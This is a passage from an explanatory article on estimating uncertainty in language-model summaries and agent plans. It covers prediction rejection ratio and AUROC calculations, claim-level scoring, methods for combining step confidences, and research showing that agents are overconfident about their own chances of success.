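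## Uncertainty about the quality of a summary

Running a program on tests gives direct evidence of whether it works. A summary has no equivalent test because it can be good in one respect and bad in another. Estimating the chance that a summary is good therefore requires deciding what "good" means.

### Four qualities of a summary

*Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Text Summarization?* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses four qualities that are common in research on text generation. Consistency means that the facts in the summary agree with the source. Relevance means that the summary contains only the important information from the source. Coherence means that the sentences form a connected whole, and fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.

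This definition of relevance, taken literally, penalises padding but not omission. Some evaluation tools therefore measure conciseness (leaving out unimportant material) separately from completeness (including everything important).

A short notice shows why the distinction matters:

> A water company tested samples from twelve sites on Monday. Eleven were clean. The sample from Mill Lane contained E. coli bacteria. The company has told residents of Mill Lane to boil their water until Friday.

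Each of these four summaries has a different fault:

| Summary | Consistent | Has the main point | Coherent | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A water company tested twelve sites on Monday. Eleven were clean." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Tests found E. coli at Mill Lane. Residents there must boil their water until Sunday." | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "They must do this until Friday. Mill Lane residents must boil their water. Tests found E. coli there." | yes | yes | no | yes |
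| "Tests finding E. coli at Mill Lane. Residents there must boiling water until Friday." | yes | yes | yes | no |

Everything in the top summary is true, but a Mill Lane resident who relied on it might drink contaminated water, while one who relied on the summary with the wrong day would still be safe.

An uncertainty score for consistency should rate the summary with the wrong day as less trustworthy than the one that omits the warning, and a score for completeness should do the opposite. A single score can't rank them both ways, so researchers have to specify which quality an uncertainty score for summaries predicts.

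Most existing uncertainty scores, such as token probabilities and semantic entropy, describe the model's output rather than a particular aspect of the summary's quality. Researchers learn what these scores predict by comparing them with separate measures of quality.

### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much of the possible gain in average quality a system gets by discarding its most uncertain outputs first. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0 on average. A negative PRR means the uncertainty score ranked the outputs worse than chance.

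To calculate it, He and colleagues first rescale quality so that the worst output in the test set gets 0 and the best gets 1. The risk of an output is one minus its rescaled quality. Four summaries are enough for an example:

| Summary | Uncertainty | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 |

The calculation adds up the risks, starting with the least uncertain summary. The order is 2, 3, 4, 1, so the running totals are 0.44, 0.97, 0.97 and 1.97, and their mean is 1.0875. The ideal order, from lowest to highest risk, gives totals of 0, 0.44, 0.97 and 1.97, with a mean of 0.845. Over all random orders, the mean is 1.231. PRR compares the three:

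PRR = (random − actual) / (random − ideal) = (1.231 − 1.0875) / (1.231 − 0.845) = 0.37

The score misplaces only one summary. Summary 4 is the best of the four but has the second-highest uncertainty, and this error removes almost two-thirds of the possible gain.

AUROC is less suitable here because it requires a cutoff between good and bad summaries. If a summary counts as good when its risk is below 0.5, the AUROC in this example is 0.75. If the cutoff is 0.6, summary 3 also counts as good and the AUROC rises to 1, even though the summaries and scores are the same. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have chosen such cutoffs quite arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

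PRR has a similar problem, because its definition varies. Vashurin and colleagues use the average quality of the outputs that remain after each step, instead of the running total of risk. In the example, averaging over every possible number of remaining summaries gives a PRR of 0.25. They also label their results "PRR 50%", which probably means the calculation stops once half of the outputs have been removed. With that limit, the same four summaries give a PRR of 0.40.

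He and colleagues probably didn't compute their published results with the formula in their paper either. With that formula, the worst possible order is exactly as far from random as the best one, so PRR cannot fall meaningfully below −1, but they report values of −1.10 and −1.12. A version based on average quality can produce such values, especially when most outputs are good and a few are very bad. It is therefore safest to compare PRR values within a single study.

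### How the quality measure changes the ranking

He et al. tested 14 uncertainty methods against 31 automatic measures of quality. The summaries came from BART, an older model built for text generation, and from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. The main datasets were XSum, which pairs BBC news articles with very short summaries, and AESLC, which treats the subject lines of emails as their summaries. A third dataset, TofuEval, contains summaries of dialogues, and people have marked the errors in those summaries.

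Twenty of the 31 measures are ratings by GPT-3.5, so the measures are less diverse than one might expect from their number. The team prompted GPT-3.5 in four ways for each of the four qualities and for overall quality. The other measures include ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, and UniEval, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text.

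The best uncertainty method often depended on the measure used. The table shows the PRR of three methods for BART's summaries of XSum articles. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigns to the whole summary. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal vector for an input is from its vectors for training examples.

| Quality measure | Quality it is meant to measure | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Mahalanobis distance |
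|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval (consistency) | consistency | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| BARTScore | consistency | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| SummaC | consistency | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CTC | consistency | −0.05 | −0.38 | −0.23 |
| ROUGE-L | relevance | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Of the nine methods tested on these summaries, sequence probability ranked best when UniEval was used to score the summaries and worst when BARTScore was used, although both are supposed to measure consistency. What an uncertainty score predicts therefore depends on how the quality is measured as well as which quality is chosen.

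Part of the disagreement arises because BARTScore and CTC compare the summary with a reference summary, whereas SummaC compares it with the source. He et al. found that the choice of comparison text could also change the rankings when GPT-3.5 was the judge. A reference summary reflects one writer's view of what matters, so an accurate summary of the hospital merger that leads with job losses may score badly against a reference that leads with the cost.

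For GPT-3.5's summaries of XSum articles, ROUGE-L and one of the GPT-3.5 ratings ranked the four uncertainty methods in exactly opposite orders. This may be a coincidence, because four methods have only 24 possible orders and He and colleagues compared many pairs of measures. Three of the methods also had nearly identical PRRs under the GPT-3.5 rating, between −0.098 and −0.104.

*Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) found the same kind of reversal with two simple methods. On XSum, with ROUGE-L as the quality measure, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for mean token entropy. With AlignScore, a model that estimates whether two texts agree in meaning, the PRR of sequence probability fell to 0.02 and that of mean token entropy rose to 0.11.

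### Comparison with human judgements

Human judgements might show which automatic measure to trust. TofuEval includes 100 summaries in which annotators marked seven types of error, such as invented information, facts attached to the wrong person and opinions presented as facts. For each type, He and colleagues scored a summary by the share of its words free of that error. They then tested four uncertainty methods that need only sampled text.

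All four methods did better than chance at finding invented information, with PRRs between 0.16 and 0.31, but none did so for all seven error types. Lexical similarity, which measures how much the wording of the sampled summaries overlaps, was the most successful. Its PRR averaged 0.21 and was negative only for contradictions. The other three methods averaged between −0.08 and −0.18.

The automatic quality measures did no better. He and colleagues used 15 of them to rank the same summaries, and every one had a negative average PRR across the error types. ROUGE-L had the lowest, at −0.26. On these dialogues, choosing summaries at random would, on average, have been a better way to find the errors that people had marked. This is a serious problem for studies that use the same measures to decide which uncertainty method works.

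He and colleagues still consider automatic measures useful for choosing a method, because lexical similarity also had the best average PRR when those measures defined quality. But two unrelated rankings of four methods would share the same top method a quarter of the time.

The comparison has other weaknesses. With 100 summaries, some error types may have occurred only a few times, which would make their PRRs unstable. The team also set the temperature to 0 to limit variation in the outputs. If that setting applied to the samples used for measuring disagreement, the samples would have been almost identical, leaving little disagreement to measure. Finally, all seven error types concern something the summary states, so a summary that left out the main point of a dialogue could still receive a perfect score.

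Human ratings of overall quality may also depend partly on how predictable the text is. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025) reports that conditional perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability given its context, was among the strongest influences on ratings by both people and GPT. An uncertainty score based on token probabilities might therefore predict ratings partly because raters prefer predictable wording.

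### Sampled summaries or token probabilities

The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues compares a larger set of uncertainty methods on question answering, translation and summarisation. For summarisation, it uses up to 2,000 XSum articles and two open models, Stable LM 2 with 12 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. Neither model had training in following instructions. The table shows PRRs for six of the methods:

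| Method | Stable LM, ROUGE-L | Stable LM, AlignScore | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Model's own True/False judgement | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Average similarity between samples | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
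| Conditional pointwise mutual information | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Methods that compare sampled summaries did best overall, while most of those based on token probabilities did no better than chance. The main exception was conditional pointwise mutual information, which accounts for how probable the summary would be without the article. Its PRR of 0.61 for Stable LM is far above any other result, but it almost disappears when quality is measured with AlignScore instead of ROUGE-L. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the limitations of ROUGE-L explain the discrepancy. ROUGE-L can give a high score to a text that differs from the reference by a single "not", and it would barely penalise the summary that says Sunday instead of Friday.

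The summaries in this test were also very poor by the benchmark's own standard. Their average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the same models' translations. The models may have written bad summaries, or they may have covered different points from the reference summaries. Either way, using uncertainty to filter out bad summaries could improve the average only slightly. If the average is 0.03 and no summary scores below zero, discarding the worst half can raise it to at most 0.06. PRR does not show how small this possible gain is, because it measures only the share of it that an uncertainty score achieves.

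#### Combining the two signals

Token probabilities and sampled outputs contain different information, so a method might do better by using both. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply an uncertainty score from token probabilities by a measure of inconsistency:

U = U_info × U_cons, where U_cons = average of (1 − g) over the samples

Here g is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the summary the user receives and one of the sampled summaries. Unlike semantic entropy, U_cons is therefore a score for the summary the user receives.

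Suppose one summary has a negative log-probability of 20 and an average similarity of 0.9 to the samples. Its combined score is 20 × (1 − 0.9), or 2. Another has a negative log-probability of 10 and an average similarity of 0.5, so its score is 10 × (1 − 0.5), or 5. Token probability alone would rank the first summary as more uncertain, perhaps only because it is longer or has unusual wording. The combined score reverses the order because the first summary agrees more closely with the samples.

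The table shows results on XSum for three open models, where the output is the most probable of the sampled summaries. Perplexity is a length-corrected version of sequence probability.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.194 | 0.164 | 0.134 |
| Average similarity between samples | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Sequence probability | 0.464 | 0.330 | 0.099 |
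| Sequence probability × inconsistency | 0.484 | 0.366 | 0.210 |
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.365 | 0.275 |
| Perplexity × inconsistency | 0.450 | 0.372 | 0.310 |

Adding inconsistency changed the PRR by less than 0.04 for Llama and Mistral, with a slight fall in one case, and helped Falcon more. The gains were much larger for translation, where the PRR of sequence probability with Llama rose from 0.376 to 0.607. Generating and comparing extra samples also takes time, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) says CoCoA might require too much computation when a system has to respond quickly. For summaries, perplexity alone provides most of the benefit and needs only one output.

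#### Why the two studies disagree

On XSum, methods that compare samples did better than token probabilities in the LM-Polygraph results but worse in the CoCoA results, often by a wide margin. The choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested a version of Mistral 7B. Its sequence probability had a PRR of 0.06 with either quality measure in LM-Polygraph and 0.33 in CoCoA.

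One possible cause is the choice of output, since the most probable of several samples may differ systematically from a summary produced another way. The quality measure could also matter, because switching from ROUGE-L to AlignScore reversed the ranking of two methods in *Decoding Uncertainty*. No study has tested either explanation separately, so the evidence does not favour one family of methods for summaries in general.

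Both studies also used small open models and very short summaries. The reference summaries in XSum average about 30 tokens, or roughly one sentence. A doctor's summary of a patient's history or a lawyer's summary of a contract contains many more facts, and an error in a single fact may matter far more than the summary's overall quality.

### Scores for single claims

A single score for a long summary does little to help the reader find an error. Suppose a summary contains ten claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent. A reader who sees "60 per cent" might reject a summary that is mostly accurate. A separate score for each claim would show which ones to check. In practice, errors are not independent, because a model that makes an early mistake may build on it.

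A claim-level method first splits the text into short statements and identifies the tokens that express each one. Some existing scores are then easy to apply to a single claim. For example, the probability of a claim can be the product of its own token probabilities. Methods that compare whole samples are harder to apply, because a sampled text may not mention the claim. If a summary says that twelve sites were tested and five of ten sampled summaries omit the number, the omissions don't show whether "twelve" is wrong.

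The most successful claim-level method in the LM-Polygraph benchmark is claim-conditioned probability. It tries to separate doubt about a fact from doubt about how to express it or what to mention next. For each token, it takes the alternatives that the model considered most likely and substitutes them into the claim. An NLI model then classifies each altered claim as equivalent to the original, contradictory or neither. The score for the token is:

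(probability of equivalent alternatives) / (probability of equivalent and contradictory alternatives)

The method treats the original token as equivalent. The claim's confidence score is the product of its token scores, and its uncertainty is one minus that product.

Suppose a summary contains the claim "Residents must boil their water until Friday", and after "until" the model gave "Friday" a probability of 0.5, "Sunday" 0.3 and "further", as in "until further notice", 0.2. If the NLI model classifies "Sunday" as a contradiction and "further" as neither a contradiction nor an entailment, the score for "Friday" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. Suppose the model also gave "their" a probability of 0.7 and "the" 0.3. Both words mean the same here, so the score for "their" is 1. If all the other tokens also score 1, the product of the scores is 0.625 and the claim's uncertainty is 0.375. Multiplying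 the ordinary token probabilities would give at most 0.35 instead of 0.625, partly because that product is lowered by the choice between "their" and "the", which doesn't affect the claim's meaning.

#### Results on biographies

Vashurin and colleagues tested claim-level methods on biographies that models wrote from memory. GPT-4 split each biography into claims, matched the claims to tokens and judged whether each claim was true. The team labelled some claims by hand to check these judgements. GPT-4 agreed with these labels on 98 per cent of 97 English claims and on 89 per cent of claims in each of the other three languages.

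About a fifth of the 2,499 claims in Mistral 7B's English biographies were unsupported. Claim-conditioned probability identified the unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for ordinary token probability and 0.62 for the model's own judgement. Across the models and languages tested, the AUROC of claim-conditioned probability ranged from 0.61 to 0.74. It was the best method everywhere except in Chinese, where the model's own judgement did equally well.

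These results may not carry over to summaries. A model writing a biography from memory invents facts because it lacks them, but a model writing a summary has the facts in its input, so its errors may come more often from misreading or confusing them. Software can also check a summary more directly, by comparing each claim with the source. SummaC does roughly this by comparing sentences from the summary with sentences from the source. This resembles running tests on a program, though the model that makes the comparison can be wrong.

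### Why claim scores miss omissions

A claim-level method can score only the claims that a summary contains. Every claim in the summary "A water company tested twelve sites on Monday. Eleven were clean" is true, and the model may have written each with high confidence. But the summary omits the boil-water notice reported in the source, so the notice gets no score.

Claim-conditioned probability has this limitation by design. Suppose the model had assigned substantial probability to both "Eleven were clean" and a sentence about E. coli. That would be a useful sign that the summary might omit something important. But the NLI model would probably classify the alternative as neither equivalent nor contradictory, and the formula leaves such alternatives out. This makes sense for checking whether a claim is true, but it removes information about what the model could have said instead.

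Invention and omission require comparisons in opposite directions. Checking for invention starts with the claims in the summary and looks for support in the source. Checking for omission starts with the important facts in the source and looks for them in the summary. These give two separate fractions:

Faithfulness = (claims that the source supports) / (claims in the summary)

Completeness = (key facts that the summary includes) / (key facts in the source)

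Suppose the water notice has three key facts that count equally: the contamination at Mill Lane, the instruction to boil water and the clean results elsewhere. The summary that omits the warning has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness of one third. A summary that omits only the instruction would have a completeness of two thirds. A Mill Lane resident would probably consider the instruction more important than the other two facts combined, so the facts may need different weights.

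Comparing sampled summaries can sometimes reveal an omission. If nine of ten samples mention the boil-water notice and the user receives the tenth, the comparison would show that something is missing. CoCoA's inconsistency term, U_cons, would also be high, although it wouldn't identify the missing fact. But if all ten samples omit the notice in the same way, U_cons is close to zero. Because CoCoA multiplies its two terms, the combined uncertainty is also close to zero, whatever the token probabilities are.

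### Predicting each quality separately

Omission and invention need different checks, so a system could give each summary several scores instead of one. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, train a predictor that estimates a summary's completeness, conciseness and faithfulness separately, using the source document but no reference summary. The training targets come from FineSurE, an evaluation tool that uses a language model to extract key facts and match them to the summary's sentences. Once trained, the predictor replaces FineSurE, which takes more resources to run.

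The scores are degrees of quality, not probabilities of being correct, so calibration needs a slightly different definition. With Y for the predicted score and T for the score from the evaluation tool, a predictor is calibrated if:

E[T | Y = p] = p, for every value of p

For example, summaries with a predicted completeness of 0.85 should have an average completeness of 0.85 as measured by FineSurE, though an individual summary may score higher or lower.

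The method corrects poor calibration by first grouping documents and summaries with similar embeddings, because a predictor may overrate one kind of text and underrate another. It then corrects each group separately using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the predicted score rises. Suppose predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to actual scores of 0.50, 0.74 and 0.66. The actual score falls between the last two predictions, so the procedure replaces both actual scores with their average, 0.70. The LM-Polygraph benchmark uses a similar technique to convert uncertainty scores into expected quality, but fits one curve for all texts. This improved calibration in the benchmark with almost no effect on PRR.

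The predictor also estimates the average score that several summarisation systems would get on the same document, which helps in deciding whether to try again. If a summary has a predicted completeness of 0.5 and the predicted average is 0.8, another system would probably include more of the key facts. If the predicted average is 0.45, the document is probably hard to summarise, and a new attempt is less likely to help.

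The paper reports better results than existing calibration methods on seven summarisation and question-answering datasets. However, its targets are scores from a language model, not human judgements. A perfectly calibrated prediction of completeness would match FineSurE's scores on average, including any mistakes about which facts matter. If FineSurE did not count the boil-water notice as a key fact, the predictor could learn to give a high completeness score to a summary that omits it.

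## Uncertainty about whether a plan will succeed

Unlike a summary, a plan usually either achieves its goal or fails, but nobody knows which until someone carries it out. By then a mistake may be hard or impossible to undo.

### What can go wrong with a plan

In automated planning, a problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

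*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used this definition to test language models. One of its settings is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six actions because it also moved the red block to the table first. The plan was still valid, so the benchmark counted it as a success.

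This small problem is enough to separate four kinds of doubt:

| Doubt | Example of failure | Can a formal checker settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can each step be carried out? | Picking up the orange block while the yellow one is on it | Yes |
| Does the plan reach the goal? | The orange block ends up on the blue one | Yes |
| Does it respect cost and preferences? | Six actions where four would do, or moving a block the user wanted left alone | Only if the problem states them |
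| Will the world respond as expected? | The hand drops a block | No |

A checker simulates the plan from the initial state, testing each action's preconditions and applying its effects, then tests whether the plan has reached the goal. PlanBench separately compares the plan's cost with that of the lowest-cost plan possible.

Both "yes" answers depend on the formal description being right. Valmeekam and colleagues made the translation easy by using fixed sentences for each action, but most requests for plans are written in ordinary language. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) had language models write the formal version for a checker. With GPT-5, the verdict on a plan's validity was correct about 96 per cent of the time. However, some of the formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, which means the checker had verified a different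 plan.

The original PlanBench results, for GPT-4 and an older model, don't show how well current models plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best recent models perform about as well as specialised planning software.

### Agreement among sampled plans

The block problem has several valid plans. GPT-4's plan moved the yellow block first and the red one second, but the opposite order also works, and so does leaving the red block where it is. Samples split among these three plans would disagree even though all are valid, as with the driver's two routes. Ten samples could also all make the same mistake, as the twenty graph programs did, such as starting by picking up the orange block while the yellow one is still on top of it.

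Comparing the plans' results, as some methods do for programs, only partly helps. The two six-action plans lead to the same final arrangement, but the four-action plan leaves the red block on the blue one. A checker could ignore that difference by testing only the goal, but it would then know whether each plan succeeds and would not need to measure agreement. Without a formal description, it is hard to know which differences matter. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends not just on their meaning, as with sentences, but also on their consequences for the task.

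Agreement between different models can also mislead. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict whether they could solve software problems. All three predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of the problems, but only 13 per cent of these predictions were right. The study tested predictions of success rather than plans, but it gives reason not to treat a second or third model as an independent check.

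### From step confidence to plan confidence

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of working. As with the ten claims in a summary, the chance that all ten work is 0.60 if failures are independent. Otherwise, it can be anything from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 when all ten steps fail in the same 5 per cent of attempts, perhaps because every step needs the same password. It is 0.50 when no attempt has more than one failure, because the ten 5 per cent risks then add up to 50 per cent.

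Good calibration of the steps doesn't remove this problem. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. A confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads, the plan works half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never works. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact result is:

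P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Multiplication gives the right answer for a plan of any length if each factor is q, the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. This can differ from p, the chance that the step succeeds across all attempts. With R for the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and ρ now for the correlation between that event and the success of the current step, the difference is:

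q − p = ρ√[p(1 − p)] × √[(1 − R)/R]

For example, if p is 0.95 and ρ is 0.1, the difference is 0.007 when R is 0.9 but 0.044 when R is 0.2. The same weak correlation therefore has a larger effect towards the end of a long plan.

Lin and colleagues measured this correlation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The language model worked as an agent, repeatedly choosing an action and then receiving a description of the result. The correlation was positive for both models they tested. After the first few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance of an unbroken run of successes. This comparison used the outcomes of individual steps, whereas most studies of agents use only the final outcome. In a separate experiment with chains of questions, the correlation was distinguishably above zero in only one of four conditions, and only by a small margin.

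When success at one step of a plan makes success at the others more likely, multiplying the steps' probabilities underestimates the chance that the whole plan succeeds. So if an agent multiplies its confidence in each step and the result is still far too high, it is probably overconfident about the individual steps.

All these calculations assume that one failed step ruins the plan. An agent that notices a failure may be able to try again. If it can retry each step once, and each attempt independently has a 0.95 chance of working, each step works with probability 0.9975 and the ten-step plan succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, which is above the earlier upper limit. The success rate can also be below the lower limit of 0.50, because the plan may not achieve its goal even if every step works as intended.

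One could instead call a step successful if the goal is still achievable after it. The plan then succeeds exactly when all its steps do, even if the agent makes mistakes and repairs them. But as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe this directly while the plan is under way, and estimating whether the goal is still achievable is the original problem.

### Carrying uncertainty through a sequence of actions

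Simpler methods can also combine step confidences. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions the product and the minimum, and *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last value, the average and the minimum. Suppose an early step has a confidence of 0.50 and the other nine have 0.99. The product is 0.46, the minimum 0.50, the average 0.94 and the last value 0.99. The average and the last value are too optimistic if a single failure ruins the plan, but the product and the minimum are too pessimistic if the agent can easily repair the early step.

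#### Weighting the steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course. With U for a step's uncertainty, W for its weight and N for the number of steps, the combined score is:

U_agent = √[(1/N) Σ (W_i U_i)²]

Squaring gives large values more influence. With equal weights, three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 have a score of 0.47, compared with an average of 0.33. Each step's uncertainty comes from the token probabilities of the agent's reasoning and action. To set the weights, a separate language model estimates how far the agent's work has drifted from the question and how poorly the latest observation fits the action. The simpler version uses the sum of these two estimates as the weight. The full version passes them to a hidden Markov model, which infers from the series of estimates whether the agent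 is on course, moderately off course or far off course. People have to label examples to train this model.

The tasks were questions that an agent answered with the help of Wikipedia or web search, and the researchers scored each method on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC averaged over three models, two versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o:

| Method | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
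|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Average of all steps | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Weights from distances | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Weights from the trained model | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Including the earlier steps helped a little on every dataset. The weights made a large difference only on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and training a model to set the weights added at most 0.014. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tried a similar scheme on other agent tasks, where trained weights beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 settings. This was not a fair test of the original method because the records lacked the agents' reasoning and the labels needed for training.

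#### Inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, take a more theoretical approach. They split the uncertainty of a decision y_t into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions:

H[y_t | x] = H[y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x] + I[y_t; y_1, …, y_(t−1) | x]

The first term is the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones. Suppose an agent is equally likely to move the yellow block or the red block first, and then always moves the other. The first move determines the second, so for the second move the remaining entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.69 nats.

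Adding both parts over all steps gives 1.39 in this example, but the agent is choosing between only two plans, and the entropy of that choice is 0.69. The sum counts the first choice twice, so it isn't the entropy of the whole plan, contrary to what Duan and colleagues claim. Both plans are also valid, so uncertainty about which one the agent will choose is no reason for concern.

The final score is less affected by double counting because it includes a correction for length. If D is a step's own uncertainty and E is the inherited part, the corrected score for one sequence of decisions simplifies to a weighted average:

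U = Σ w_t D_t / Σ w_t, where w_t = 1 + E_t / D_t

In practice, the method is therefore closer to that of Zhao and colleagues than the theory suggests. Both use some form of weighted average of the steps' individual uncertainties.

The method estimates the two parts by running each task to the end ten times. At each step, it samples ten possible decisions and follows one. The inherited part is large when the other decisions are worded differently from the one followed, so two commands with the same effect can add uncertainty because they look different.

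Duan and colleagues tested five models on tasks in a Linux operating system, such as finding a particular file, and compared the method's scores with whether the agent succeeded. The AUROC averaged 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the average of ordinary step entropies. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. These are small gains for a method that requires about a hundred samples per step. The method also assumes a deterministic environment, where the same actions always produce the same results, which excludes cases like the dropped block.

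#### Learning from complete attempts

Another option is to learn from examples which patterns precede failure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with the full record of an attempt, known as its trajectory. According to *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), the method computes 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how stable confidence is and how it changes between steps. A logistic regression converts these features into a probability that the attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report better calibration and ranking than existing methods on eight benchmarks. The method needs graded attempts for training. Because it uses the complete record, it can help decide whether to accept a result but not whether to let the agent start.

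Training may be necessary because a raw score can mean different things in different tasks. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The probability of the generated text predicted success with an AUROC of 0.21 and 0.30, so successful attempts tended to have less probable text. Length may be responsible, since a longer text has a lower total probability and some requests take many steps. The models' stated confidence predicted success about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 and 0.52.

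### How well agents predict their own success

An agent can also estimate its chance of success directly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with ten models on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. After every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, the model estimated the probability that it would eventually solve the problem. The researchers compared each estimate with the final outcome.

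All ten models were overconfident. Only four were significantly better at ranking problems at the end than after the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models worked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which improved the ranking at first, and slowly on the others, which later made the ranking worse. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

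Overconfidence can lead to bad decisions even when the model reasons sensibly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those were too high, so they accepted too many contracts they could not fulfil. Some models became more selective after several failures, while others hardly changed.

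Kaddour and colleagues used one agent to do the work and another, running the same model, to estimate the first agent's chance of success. They took 100 problems from the harder SWE-bench Pro and asked for estimates before, during and after the work. The outcome was again whether the final code solved the problem.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
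|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made before any code existed ranked the problems slightly better than those made after reviewing the finished code. With 100 problems, none of these differences was statistically significant, but they went in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the reviewing agent more confident and leads it to give less weight to the difficulty of the problem.

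Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for the GPT model. But the model's confidence fell by about the same amount for working and failing code, so the ranking did not improve. Platt scaling, which requires graded examples, reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more for failing code than for working code, though the difference could be due to chance.

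Confidence usually fell during the work, whether or not the attempt succeeded. This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which the Sonnet models' confidence rose. The studies used different models and problems, but the difference in the questions they asked may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to assess a partial record and look for signs of confusion.

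Overconfidence also varies between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer open models to predict their success on computer-terminal tasks before starting. GLM-5.2's predictions were 13 to 15 percentage points too high on average, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's were 38 to 41 points too high.

#### Training an agent to predict the outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to state its confidence at every step. Several actions may be reasonable at any point, so the training ignores whether a step was correct and uses only the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a stated confidence c, the main part of the reward is:

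reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is one minus the Brier score of a single prediction, and on average it is highest when c equals the true probability of success.

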